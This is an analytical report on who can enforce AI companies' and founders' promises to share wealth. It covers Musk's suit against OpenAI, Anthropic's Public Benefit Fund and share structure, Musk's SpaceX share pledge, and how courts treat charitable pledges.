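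Musk would find it hard to win an appeal, because appeal courts seldom overturn findings of fact, such as when he learned of the alleged breach. Gonzalez Rogers hinted that he would struggle, according to Fortune (2026). The advisory jury may give him some room for argument, because its verdict has no formal weight with a higher court, as the law professor Shari Diamond told Bloomberg Law (*Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal*, 2026). The higher court would review Gonzalez Rogers's decision, not the jury's. Even if Musk won the appeal, he would still have to prove that a trust existed.

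The courts may never answer the question, because the case could settle first. In July Gonzalez Rogers appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole dispute, including Musk's remaining competition claims and OpenAI's counterclaims. Musk could give up his appeal in return for concessions to his own AI business, and such a deal would not help the charity he said he was defending. His companies' separate competition lawsuit against OpenAI, due for trial in Texas in March 2027, does not concern the founding promise.

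### Who can sue over what

Musk got as far as a trial because he was a donor. Other people can enforce other kinds of commitment.

| Who | What they can enforce | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Donor | The terms of a gift for a specific purpose | Proving that the gift had such terms |
| State attorney general | A charity's duty to use its assets for its purpose | The attorney general may decide not to act |
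| Contractual counterparty | Whatever the contract promises it | It can also agree to weaken or cancel the contract |
| Shareholder in a public benefit corporation | The directors' duty to balance profit and public benefit | Owning enough shares, and then showing that no sensible person would have agreed with the directors |
| Member of the public | Usually nothing | No standing |

Musk's standing to sue as a donor depended on whether his gifts had created a trust, which was itself in dispute. Without a trust, he was just a former supporter. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a business law professor, told Fortune (2025) that a donor without a binding contract cannot stop a nonprofit from converting to a for-profit. OpenAI also argued that Musk lacked standing because he had given some of the money through an intermediary. Gonzalez Rogers rejected that argument in January 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI,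 Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*). Had she accepted it, many people who give through donor-advised funds might have been unable to enforce the terms of their gifts.

A donor's own behaviour can also defeat the claim. OpenAI argued that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire its staff for a rival company. This defence applies to people who have acted unfairly in the matter they are suing over. The jury did not reach this argument, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

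A party to a written contract avoids most of these difficulties because it can point to a signed clause. California's attorney general signed a memorandum with OpenAI in 2025. If OpenAI breaks one of its terms, the state can rely on that document and need not reconstruct what the founders meant in 2015.

Members of the public have the weakest position, even though a promise to benefit humanity is supposed to help them. Contract law sometimes lets outsiders sue if the parties clearly meant to give them a right, but a promise to "humanity" does not single anyone out. If everyone could sue, a company could face thousands of contradictory lawsuits over what humanity needs. The public can petition an attorney general, as the coalition of nonprofits and labour leaders did over OpenAI, but then depends on that office to act.

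### Shareholders and the Delaware rules

OpenAI's business is now a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit. A shareholder can do little to enforce that duty. Suppose a company's stated benefit is to make AI useful to everyone. Its directors read a report on donating 5% of profits, discuss it and decide to donate nothing, because they would rather spend the money on research. A charity that had hoped for a grant cannot sue, since the Delaware Code gives directors no duty to the people who would enjoy the public benefit.

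A shareholder with 3% of the company can sue but will probably lose. Courts uphold directors' informed, disinterested decisions unless no sensible person would approve them, and a sensible person could easily approve spending on research. The same rule would have protected the directors from a shareholder who objected to a 5% donation, so it leaves the choice to them.

Even directors who fail the test may not have to pay damages. Delaware companies can generally excuse their directors from damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith or disloyalty. Failing to balance competing interests counts as neither of these unless the directors had a conflict of interest or the certificate provides otherwise. Owning shares in the company does not by itself create a conflict, although a director with a large holding gains personally when the board favors profit.

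Shareholders need a 2% stake to sue, worth about $17 billion at OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion. They may combine their holdings, but few groups of small investors could reach that figure. If OpenAI listed on a stock exchange, $2 million of shares would be enough. This would give thousands more investors the power to sue, but most of them would have bought the shares to make money and would gain nothing from forcing the company to be more generous. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, has a charitable purpose and a huge holding, but at the recapitalisation most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board.

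The Delaware Code's subchapter on public benefit corporations no longer requires a two-thirds vote to change the stated benefit. Delaware's general rule applies instead, so the board proposes an amendment and holders of a majority of the voting shares must approve it. OpenAI also needs the Foundation's consent to change its mission.

### Whether attorneys general are enough

One could reply that none of this matters much for OpenAI, because the attorneys general of California and Delaware already protect its charitable assets. They don't have to prove that a donor attached conditions to a gift, and they can step in before a deal closes. They have also achieved more so far. OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control after talks with both offices, and it accepted conditions, whereas Musk has yet to win any remedy in his lawsuit.

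Limited resources are a weakness of state enforcement, though perhaps not a decisive one. The expert witnesses at Musk's trial charged between $1,375 and $5,000 an hour, and OpenAI and Microsoft hired some of the best-known law firms in the country. A state office has many other cases and cannot spend that much on each. But it can hire help, as Delaware did when it hired an investment bank to analyse the restructuring, and the Foundation pays for some investigations under California's memorandum.

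Politics is harder to fix because the attorneys general answer to voters in two states that together have about 0.5% of the world's population, while OpenAI's beneficiaries are everyone. An official who wants to be re-elected has reason to care about jobs and tax revenue from one of California's most valuable companies, but may also win votes by being tough on it. Either way, a farmer in Malawi has little influence on the decision, and a future attorney general may not care about the issue.

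Both offices settled with OpenAI over the restructuring without taking it to court. That may have been reasonable. If an attorney general has a 40% chance of winning $100 billion for a charity, a settlement worth more than $40 billion is better on average than a trial, and it comes sooner. But the office pays for the trial while the charity receives the money, so the office may be tempted to accept less. Outsiders can't tell whether that happened here, because neither attorney general's published terms include a value for the claim the nonprofit gave up.

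Settlements also leave the law unclear and much of the evidence private. Musk's trial put Brockman's journal and weeks of sworn testimony on the public record. James Rubinowitz, a lawyer who teaches about AI in litigation, told Local News Matters that OpenAI had won but that the worst evidence about its governance was now permanently public. A private lawsuit that fails can therefore still help the next person who tries to hold a company to its promises.

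The attorneys general have a say over OpenAI because it began as a charity. A company that has always been a business has no charitable assets for them to protect, so they have no comparable power to make it keep a promise to share its profits. They can act against false advertising, but a vague promise about the future is rarely specific enough to be false. For most AI developers, a contract or the company's certificate of incorporation has to give someone else the power to enforce the promise.

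### What to look for in an enforcer

An observer should first be able to name the person or body with standing to sue if the company broke its promise, and that standing should be put in writing. Musk spent more than a year arguing about whether he had standing, a question that a one-page gift agreement might have settled in 2015.

The enforcer also needs enough money to last through a case against a very rich defendant. Musk could afford it, but few charities could unless the company had agreed to pay their legal costs or had given them assets at the start. The enforcer needs information just as much, because if it learns of a breach from the newspapers, it may learn too late. A right to see audited accounts, or to receive notice before any change, helps prevent that.

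Finally, the enforcer needs a reason to act, preferably one that matches the promise. Musk's motives were mixed, since he owned a competing AI company and in 2025 had led an unsuccessful $97 billion bid for the nonprofit's assets. A body that would receive the money and must spend it on the intended beneficiaries has a better reason. Its job is easier if the company owes a definite sum on a definite date, because a default is then clear and each missed payment usually starts a new time limit for suing.

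## Anthropic: the Public Benefit Fund and who controls it

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, has set aside nearly 5% of its shares for the public benefit but still owns them. It announced the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund on 18 October 2026, a month before its record stock market listing. The fund is a subsidiary of Anthropic, whereas the OpenAI Foundation is a charity that appoints the directors of OpenAI's business. *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic describes the two as roughly comparable.

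### What Anthropic has promised

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) committed 5% of the company's shares to the Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The fund can receive another 2%, "at the board's discretion", for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. Anthropic wholly owns the fund, which is a limited liability company. The fund may not use its Anthropic shares for lobbying or political giving, but this rule doesn't cover the company's other money.

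Anthropic had contributed 846.84 million shares to the fund by the time it listed on 19 November, according to the Japanese news report *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The contribution implies that stockholders had approved it, although *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) still described the 5% as a plan three days after the listing. The baseline, the offering price of $83 a share, is now public, so the first threshold is about $124.50. In October, *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* (The Straits Times) reported that Anthropic would publish details of the fund's governance "in the coming months".

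At the offering price, the fund's shares are worth $70.3 billion. Other estimates differ because they count the company's shares differently. Five percent of the outstanding shares would be worth about $55 billion. A fully diluted count adds shares the company has promised but not yet issued, such as those behind employees' options. *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* (Mascarenhas and Lipschultz) valued Anthropic at roughly $1.5 trillion on that basis, which would make 5% worth $75 billion.

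Anthropic appears to have calculated the fund's 5% stake from a fully diluted share count taken before the offering. If 846.84 million shares are 5%, the total was about 16.9 billion. A valuation of $1.5 trillion at $83 a share implies about 18.1 billion, and the new shares that Anthropic sold account for most of the difference. The fund's stake has therefore probably fallen to about 4.7% already. Like the OpenAI Foundation's stake, it will keep falling as the company issues stock unless the board adds to it.

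### How large the fund could become

If each 50% rise counts from the previous threshold, the thresholds are as follows.

| Share price | Multiple of the offering price | Most the board may have added |
|---|---|---|
| $124.50 | 1.5 | 2% |
| $186.75 | 2.25 | 4% |
| $280 | 3.4 | 6% |
| $420 | 5.1 | 8% |
| $630 | 7.6 | 10% |

A tenfold rise would take the share price to $830, past the fifth threshold but short of the sixth, at about $945. The original shares would then be worth about $700 billion, and the board could add another 10% of a company worth about $15 trillion. The board is not required to add anything, so about two-thirds of the fund's potential size at that price is optional.

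The wording of the October announcement also allows a more generous reading, in which each $41.50 rise in the share price, equal to 50% of the baseline, passes another threshold. A tenfold rise would then pass 18 thresholds and allow another 36%. The two readings differ by trillions of dollars, but no recipient could bring a claim based on either, because the board may decline every addition.

Anthropic contrasts this arrangement with the practice of giving executives larger share awards as a company grows. "We are instead directing that equity to the public benefit," it said, according to Qazinform's *Anthropic pledges shares for public good*. The formula resembles such an award, which typically pays out in stages as the company's value passes a series of targets. But an executive usually has a contract and can sue if the company reaches a target and withholds the shares. The fund has no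 such right, though Anthropic could give it one by changing "may" to "must".

### What owning the fund means

Suppose a company has 100 shares. Outside investors hold 95, and the company's wholly owned subsidiary holds the other 5. The investors still own everything, because they own the company, which owns the subsidiary and its 5 shares. If the subsidiary gives its shares to a hospital, the investors own 95% and the hospital owns 5%. If the company cancels those shares instead, the investors still own 100% and no outsider has lost anything. American accounting rules reflect this by not counting a parent's shares as outstanding while its subsidiary holds them.

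Anthropic's contribution is therefore closer to earmarking shares than to giving them away, because the money stays within the company's reach until it leaves the fund. The sole owner of an LLC can normally rewrite its rules, replace its managers or close it. A later board could presumably narrow the fund's purpose or sell its shares to pay for computing power, unless a contract with an outsider or a clause in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation prevents this.

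Anthropic may one day be tempted to take the shares back. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), it had about $70.7 billion of contractual commitments falling due in the twelve months after 30 September, almost exactly what the fund's shares were worth at the offering price. Anthropic does not need the fund's shares now, because it expects to keep about $117 billion from the share sales. But its commitments total roughly $900 billion over a longer period, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, so if its revenue fell, the fund could be an obvious source of cash.

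Anthropic chose an LLC over a charity so that it could switch between forms of giving. It says the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly, such as workers who lose out to AI. This flexibility is a real advantage, because a charity must serve charitable purposes and so might have trouble paying people who have lost their jobs but aren't poor. Anthropic keeps research and discounts for nonprofits inside the company because they also have commercial value.

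But the need for flexibility doesn't explain why Anthropic has to own the fund. Independent trustees could have equally broad powers to make grants, investments and direct payments, and could owe a duty to the public instead of to Anthropic. If an LLC holds no charitable assets, a state attorney general also lacks the powers that California and Delaware used over OpenAI. The 5% annual payout rule for private foundations doesn't apply to an ordinary LLC either.

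Musk responded to the announcement by recommending that Anthropic give the shares "directly to the public". Such a gift would be hard to reverse, but at the offering price it would come to only about $9 for each person in the world, or about $200 for each American if only Americans received shares. A fund can concentrate the money where it does more good, if it eventually spends it.

None of the money had left the fund by 21 November, according to Faisal. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* describes $200 million for studying AI's effect on workers as the fund's first announced commitment, but Anthropic had made that commitment before it announced the fund. A separate $50 million gift to the city of San Francisco came from elsewhere in the company. A new fund is likely to take more than a month to make grants, so its record so far is weak evidence of what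 it will do.

### The claim that a fifth will serve the public

Anthropic says roughly 20% of its shares will go to public purposes. This figure combines the fund with the seven co-founders' pledge to donate 80% of their equity and a programme that matches employees' donations. In the table, the founders' part comes from the holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and the employees' part comes from an estimate by the news site TechCrunch, as reported by UA.News. The percentages are based on the 16.9 billion shares implied by the size of the fund.

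| Part | Shares | Percentage of the company | Who would give the shares away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 million | 5.0% | Anthropic |
| Founders' pledges | About 1,360 million | 8.0% | Each founder |
| Employees' pledges | About 240 million | 1.4% | Each employee |
| Company match | Over 550 million | 3.2% | Anthropic, when employees donate |

These add up to just under 18%. Later pledges may explain the gap, since Anthropic's reserve of 550 million shares covers only pledges made before 30 September. The total excludes any further additions to the fund.

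Less than a third of the promised amount is in the fund, and the largest part belongs to seven people, any of whom could change their mind. The 20% is therefore a forecast of what many separate donors will give, whereas the OpenAI Foundation's 26% was a single stake that a charity already owned.

The size of a pledge also matters for the safety argument. In the two-firm race described earlier, under the same assumptions, fully credible 5% pledges from both firms would lower the risk of disaster only from 67% to about 65%, and 20% pledges would lower it to about 60%.

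### Five kinds of share

Anthropic owns the fund, so the fund's future depends on who controls the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Founders and public investors | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners, and the fund | None on general matters | Yes |
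| F | A company that belongs to the founders, which holds one share | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic's Class N stock carries no general vote, so the founders and managers who control the fund can't use its shares to strengthen their own position. The shares generally convert to voting Class A shares when an unaffiliated party acquires them, so a charity that received some from the fund could vote, though it could not outvote the founders. OpenAI's Class N stock, which gives the OpenAI Foundation its control, has almost nothing in common with Anthropic's besides the name.

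The founders' single share keeps its 50.1% of the general vote no matter how much new stock Anthropic issues. A majority of the seven members of their holding company decides how it votes, so any four of them control the result, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Without the founders' support, the other stockholders could not pass or block a resolution asking the company to spend the fund faster.

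### The trust and the seventh seat

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company, to keep the company to its public purpose. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the founders believed that laws and norms did not yet limit AI companies as they do makers of other powerful technologies. They wanted a legal structure that would commit the company to safety and responsibility while letting investors earn a profit.

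The trust formally elects four of the seven directors, and the general vote, which the founders control, elects the other three. But for one of its four seats, the trust nominates the director and needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove them. The founders are likely to control this committee, according to an Associated Press report on Boston 25 News. One of them, Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei, sits on it. The trust can therefore fill only three seats freely, the same number as the founders.

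Suppose the share price passes $124.50 and the board considers adding 2% to the fund. The three directors the trust chose on its own vote in favour, and the three the founders elected vote against. The seventh director, who owes the seat to both sides, decides the vote. The trust has a majority only if this director sides with it, and it could not replace them after an unwelcome vote unless the committee agreed.

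The founders might not oppose the addition. A 2% stake at that price would be worth about $45 billion, and since they own around 9% of the company on a fully diluted basis, giving it away would eventually cost them about $4 billion. If they keep their pledges, they will donate four-fifths of that money anyway, so they would lose about $0.8 billion of personal wealth. The other $3.2 billion or so would go to causes the company chooses instead of causes the founders choose. A board that trusted the founders' judgement more than its own could therefore leave the fund as it is.

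The trustees serve one-year terms, which the trust can renew without limit, and choose their own successors by majority vote after notifying the nominating committee. The trust has five places, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. Anthropic has also recruited Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, for his experience of how economies respond to disruption. This could help in deciding how to support workers, but the trustees don't run the fund.

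### Who can change or enforce the trust

The trust is mostly subject to the formal rights of people it is supposed to restrain. Anthropic can enforce the trust agreement, as can groups of stockholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough. Under the original design, large enough supermajorities of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. On the blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust. He expects the founders to largely run Anthropic for as long as their special share exists.

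Unusually, employees receive Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, so those who have pledged the most have the most say over whether to overrule the trust. This may favour people who care about sharing, but they still work for the founders.

Neither the public nor a charity hoping for a grant can enforce the trust agreement. Stockholders can, but they have little reason to demand more generosity because they are better off if the fund never gives its shares away.

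According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic's board will divide into three groups of directors with staggered three-year terms once most of the founders have left and their special share has lapsed. Staggering the terms makes a hostile takeover slower. If the trust's special stock also disappears, the directors must still follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. Mowshowitz expects the trust to gain real control when enough founders leave, but describes it as a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety.

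### Experts on the structure

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that the trust had limited power to hold Anthropic to account. It "cannot determine the everyday decisions" of the directors or managers. If it disagrees with them, it has to go to the trouble of removing directors, and it may not be able to remove a majority. This objection is strong for decisions such as whether to spend $1 billion or $10 billion from the fund in a given year, because the trust is unlikely to remove directors over them.

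Gadinis also sees an advantage in the legal form, because a public benefit corporation's directors can consider more than price when someone offers to buy the company. Twitter's directors had little choice but to accept Musk's offer, which was far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. Anthropic's founders could also use their majority to protect the company from a bidder who wanted to close the fund.

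Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test would come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". She added that people in Silicon Valley may be so convinced they are helping humanity that they don't ask how to measure it. Her point about measurement applies to the fund because "public benefit" could cover payments to unemployed workers, safety research or free access to Claude. Free access might also win Anthropic customers, so independent grantmakers would be better placed to judge it than people who also want the company to grow.

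Stock market rules make it harder for Anthropic to back out of its commitment unnoticed. Gadinis expects Anthropic to reveal more as a listed company because investors will ask questions and the company will want their trust. The fund's size is also public to within a few thousand shares, so the press would probably notice if it shrank without making grants. Anthropic also plans to publish a report on progress towards its mission. Concern for its reputation could therefore protect the original 5% quite well, even if no outsider can enforce it. The optional additions are less protected, because the board would not break a promise by adding nothing.

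### The six questions

| Question | The first 5% | The optional 2% additions |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes what to whom, and in which document? | Anthropic has moved shares to its own subsidiary. The October announcement names no outside recipient to whom it owes them | Nobody owes anything. The board has a power, not a duty |
| What triggers the duty, and how much is due? | Anthropic has contributed 846.84 million shares, but the announcement set no date for giving them away | Each 50% rise above $83 allows up to 2% |
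| Who can enforce it? | No outside beneficiary | Nobody |
| Who can change it? | Anthropic, as the fund's sole owner | The board, each time |
| Who controls the money? | Ultimately Anthropic, which promised details of governance later | The same |
| What has been delivered? | Shares to the fund, but no money from it by 21 November 2026 | Nothing. The price was $88.91 on 20 November, below the first threshold |

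Anthropic could improve most of these answers without making the fund larger. It could give the shares to independent trustees, or sign a contract to transfer a fixed fraction of them to outside charities every year.

### Laws that would force companies to share

A government can take this choice away from the company. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a US sovereign wealth fund that would give the public a 50% stake in leading AI companies. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) listed the plan among the political issues facing Anthropic's listing. Half of Anthropic at its offering valuation would be about $750 billion, more than ten times the value of the Public Benefit Fund. The public would own its stake by law, so the company could not take it back, although a later Congress could.

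Voters have become more hostile to AI. In a poll cited by The National, 64% of American adults said the technology was developing too fast. But President Trump opposes AI regulation, and in September 2026 technology executives signed a statement of intent on internal controls, which their White House hosts called a "morally binding" agreement.

A company that fears a 50% public stake has a selfish reason to offer something smaller first. Anthropic announced its 5% four months after Sanders's proposal, and OpenAI has proposed giving the US government 5% of its shares. The timing fits this explanation, but Anthropic also had to settle its share structure before listing.

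Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has supported a milder form of compulsory sharing. In May 2025, a year before Sanders's proposal, he suggested a "token tax" that would take perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue and redistribute it. On Anthropic's revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a 3% tax would come to about $500 million, or roughly $2 billion a year. Mowshowitz reports an adjusted operating margin of 11%, so the tax would take more than a quarter of the company's adjusted operating profit.

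Supporting such a tax costs a company far less than paying it. If Amodei's support raises the chance of a $2 billion annual tax by one percentage point, the expected cost to Anthropic is $20 million a year, which an insincere company might accept in exchange for a better reputation. The expected cost rises to $600 million a year if his support raises the chance by 30 points. An endorsement is therefore much better evidence of sincerity when a bill is close to passing and the company's position could decide the vote.

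A law also binds competitors, so it appeals to a company that wants to share but fears losing ground by doing so alone, much as an assurance contract would. But it can also appeal to an insincere company that expects the law to hurt its rivals more. For example, a tax on revenue is hardest on firms with thin margins, while a tax on profit doesn't affect unprofitable firms. Observers can learn more from the details of the tax a company supports than from its general enthusiasm for taxes, especially if that tax would cost it more than its rivals.

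A company that wants to remove the doubt could sign a contract to pay the same amount as the tax if Congress hasn't acted by a certain date. Its support for the law would then cost it money whether or not the law passed. If it fears being the only one to pay, it could make the contract take effect only if its main rivals sign too.

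## Personal pledges by founders and owners

A fifth of Anthropic is meant to serve the public, and the largest part of that fifth belongs to the company's seven co-founders. Personal pledges like theirs can be far larger than a company's gift, but each depends on one person continuing to want to give and, after the donor's death, on a will. Most are statements of intent, but some donors have signed a contract or given the assets away at once.

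### What Anthropic's founders have pledged

Each of Anthropic's founders has pledged to give 80% of their personal Anthropic shares to charity. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, announced the pledge in an essay in January 2026, and Anthropic repeated it in its October listing documents, according to World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善*. Pollard values the pledged shares at $112 billion at the offering price, well above the $70 billion in the company's own fund. But the listing documents describe the pledges as voluntary and revocable. The founders have not set dates or chosen recipients, and they may give through charities, private foundations or donor-advised funds.

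Even the 80% is ambiguous. If a founder sells half of their shares, invests the proceeds elsewhere and donates 80% of the remaining shares, only 40% of the original holding has gone to charity. Whether this keeps the pledge depends on when one counts the shares. The Associated Press (2026) describes the pledge as covering 80% of the founders' wealth, which would include the proceeds of the sale.

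The founders would keep control of Anthropic after giving the shares away. World Journal explains that each founder keeps a say in the founders' 50.1% vote as long as they hold at least 2% of the Class A shares they had at the listing. This makes the pledge easier to keep, but it also means that the founders would be sharing only their money.

No transfer under the pledge is publicly known. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said at least one co-founder would donate within weeks to Trump Accounts, a federal programme of investment accounts for children. Pollard reports that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in 2025 so as not to profit from them. They have not named the nonprofit, so outsiders cannot trace the money, but the couple no longer own the shares.

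### Matching what employees give

Anthropic gives three shares for every one that longer-serving staff donate and matches newer staff one for one, according to UA.News. About half the staff take part. The news site TechCrunch estimates that they have pledged about $23 billion and that the company would add $53 billion, which implies that roughly two-thirds of the pledged shares qualify for the higher rate.

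The match gives employees a reason to keep their word. Someone on the higher rate who keeps 1,000 shares instead of donating them is $83,000 richer at the offering price, but their chosen charity loses $332,000. An employee who values a dollar given to charity at 30 cents would donate the shares only if they were matched, because the charity would then receive four dollars for every dollar donated. For the same reason, taking part in the scheme is weaker evidence of generosity than an unmatched gift.

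Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, so the scheme has hardly had its test.

### A SpaceX share for every child

On 19 October 2026, the day after Anthropic announced its fund, Elon Musk promised on X to give one of his SpaceX shares to every child in America the following year. SpaceX, a rocket company, owns the AI developer xAI. The National valued the gift at $10.7 billion, assuming 73 million children and a share price of $146. That was about 1.2% of Musk's wealth, according to The Pulse of NH's *Elon Musk vows to give a share of SpaceX stock*. Musk did not explain who would qualify or how he would distribute the shares.

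On 25 November, SpaceX (2026) said it would put one newly issued share into every "currently active" Trump Account and that Musk would match it. Lin (2026) reports in *Elon Musk vows a SpaceX share for 'all kids in America'* that Musk then said the company's shares were due in December 2026 and his own in June 2027, when he is first allowed to dispose of his stock. By the time of the announcement, the share price had fallen to $127, so Musk's part was worth about $8.9 billion for 70 million accounts.

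The company's half dilutes every shareholder by about 0.5%. Musk owns roughly 45% of SpaceX, so the other shareholders bear about $4.9 billion of the cost.

The total also depends on which accounts count as "active". The government opened more than 60 million of the accounts automatically, and SpaceX has not said whether accounts that no parent has claimed will qualify. If only the other 10 million or so qualify, each round of shares would be worth about $1.3 billion. Musk has written that every child will receive two shares, which suggests that unclaimed accounts will qualify too.

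| | Anthropic's founders | Anthropic's staff scheme | Musk and SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | An essay, repeated in the listing documents | Employees' pledges, and a share reserve described in the listing documents | Posts on X and a company announcement |
| Date | January and October 2026 | The reserve covers pledges made before 30 September 2026 | October and November 2026 |
| Deadline | None | None publicly known | December 2026 for SpaceX, June 2027 for Musk |
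| Recipient | Not named | Charities that employees choose | Active Trump Accounts |
| Enforcement | None, since the pledges are revocable | No terms publicly known | No contract publicly known |
| Transferred | Nothing publicly known | No total publicly known | Nothing by 28 November 2026 |

Musk promised about 1% of his SpaceX shares, while the founders pledged 80% of their Anthropic shares. But his promise has a date and a countable amount, so anyone will be able to check by July 2027 whether he kept it. No one will be able to check the founders' pledge this way while they are alive.

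### When a court will enforce a pledge

American courts do not normally enforce a promise to make a gift. A contract requires consideration, which means each side gives or promises something in return. Courts have been more flexible with promises to charities, and they usually look for one of two things.

A pledge can become binding if the charity takes on a duty in return. In *Helfenstein's Estate*, a Pennsylvania case from 1875, a donor had signed a note promising money to trustees but died before they accepted it. The court treated the note as an offer, which his death cancelled. Had the trustees accepted in time and taken on the duties the note described, that would have been enough consideration to make the promise binding. New York's highest court went further in 1927. A donor had promised Allegheny College $5,000, paid $1,000 and then changed her mind. The court held her estate liable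 for the rest because the college, by accepting the first payment, had taken on a duty to name a scholarship after her.

The other is reliance, meaning that the charity has acted on the promise and would suffer if the donor backed out. A hospital that has signed a building contract because of a pledge has a good case. In 1989 the highest court in Massachusetts refused to enforce a dying man's spoken promise of $25,000 to a synagogue, which had put the money in its budget but had not spent anything because of the promise. A few courts, notably in Iowa, have enforced pledges without either consideration or reliance.

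Large charities therefore ask major donors to sign a pledge agreement. It names the charity, the amount and the payment dates, records what the charity will do in return, states that the charity will rely on the money, and binds the donor's estate. In most states a signature does not replace consideration, but a well-drafted agreement provides it and leaves little to dispute.

The Anthropic founders' pledge would fail these tests. It names no charity that could accept it, and nobody could reasonably start building a hospital in reliance on a promise described as revocable. Investors can sue over false statements in listing documents, but a founder who later changes their mind has not made the statement false. If a founder died, the heirs would have to honor the pledge only as far as the will required.

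Courts' flexibility in enforcing pledges to charities may not extend to Musk's promise, because it is to children, and a promise to give an individual a gift is the textbook example of an unenforceable promise. SpaceX also warned in its announcement that the contributions are only intended and may need approval from others. Once the children receive the shares, they own them and Musk cannot take them back, though families generally cannot sell them for five years.

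### Gifts without a payout date

A donor cannot take back a gift to a donor-advised fund. Once the gift is made, there is no longer a promise to enforce, so no court has to decide whether there was consideration.

But federal law does not say when a donor-advised fund must pay the money out. A founder could put $10 billion of shares into an account and recommend no grants for 20 years. A private foundation of the same size would have to pay out roughly $500 million a year, though it could usually count grants to a donor-advised fund towards that minimum. The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* notes that foundations must also file public tax returns. The charities that run donor-advised funds report their total grants, not the grants from each account, so outsiders often can't tell whether a particular donor's money has been paid out.

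An agreement between the donor and the fund to pay out a tenth of the account each year would repair most of this.

### Giving and still getting richer

Donors can keep their pledges and still grow richer. Suppose a founder has 100 million shares worth $100 each and pledges to give away 80% of them over 20 years. Giving away 7.7% of the remaining shares at the end of each year would achieve that. If the share price rises by 10% a year, the founder's stake would still grow from $10 billion to about $13.5 billion over those 20 years.

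| Year | Shares left | Share price | Founder's wealth | Total given so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 million | $100 | $10.0 billion | $0 |
| 5 | 67 million | $161 | $10.8 billion | $4.4 billion |
| 10 | 45 million | $259 | $11.6 billion | $9.1 billion |
| 20 | 20 million | $673 | $13.5 billion | $19.7 billion |

The founder has kept the pledge exactly and given away nearly twice the original fortune, counting each gift at its value on the day it was made, yet is a third richer than at the start. The founder's wealth falls only if each year's gifts exceed that year's growth in the value of the shares. If the shares grow 10% a year, that means giving away more than 9.1% of the holding each year.

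Musk's plans are an extreme case. On Thanksgiving Day he said he would donate another share to every child each year. He owned more than 6.4 billion SpaceX shares in August, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Pledges a SpaceX Share to Every Kid in America*, so giving away 70 million a year would use up about 1.1% of them. At that rate his shares would last about 90 years, and his holding would gain value in any year the price rose by more than about 1.1%.

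A donor's rising wealth is therefore poor evidence of a broken promise. The number of shares the donor has given away is better evidence, but that number may stay at zero for decades if the pledge has no schedule. Before year 20, a founder who plans to give everything that year looks the same as one who plans to give nothing.

### The record of the Giving Pledge

Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started the Giving Pledge in 2010. Its members publicly commit to give most of their wealth to philanthropy "either during their lifetimes or in their wills", as quoted in Quartz's *OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to give away the majority of his wealth*. The pledge had nearly 260 members by the end of 2025, including Musk. According to The Independent's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman joins Giving Pledge*, Altman joined in May 2024, when critics were already complaining that nobody checked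 whether members followed through.

The Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive research group, reviewed the Giving Pledge after 15 years. It found that the original American members' combined wealth had grown by 283% and that much of their giving had gone to private foundations, as Observer's *Meet the 14 Billionaire Families and Individuals Who Joined the Giving Pledge* (2025) reports. Of 22 American members who had died, the Institute judged that eight had met the pledge.

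The first of these findings is open to good objections. Growth of 283% over 15 years is about 9.4% a year, while the S&P 500 index of large American companies rose more than fivefold. Members' fortunes could therefore have grown this much even if they were giving away 2% or 3% a year. The 283% also covers only members who are still billionaires, so it leaves out anyone who gave enough to stop being one. The pledge allows giving by will, so a living member who has given little has not broken it.

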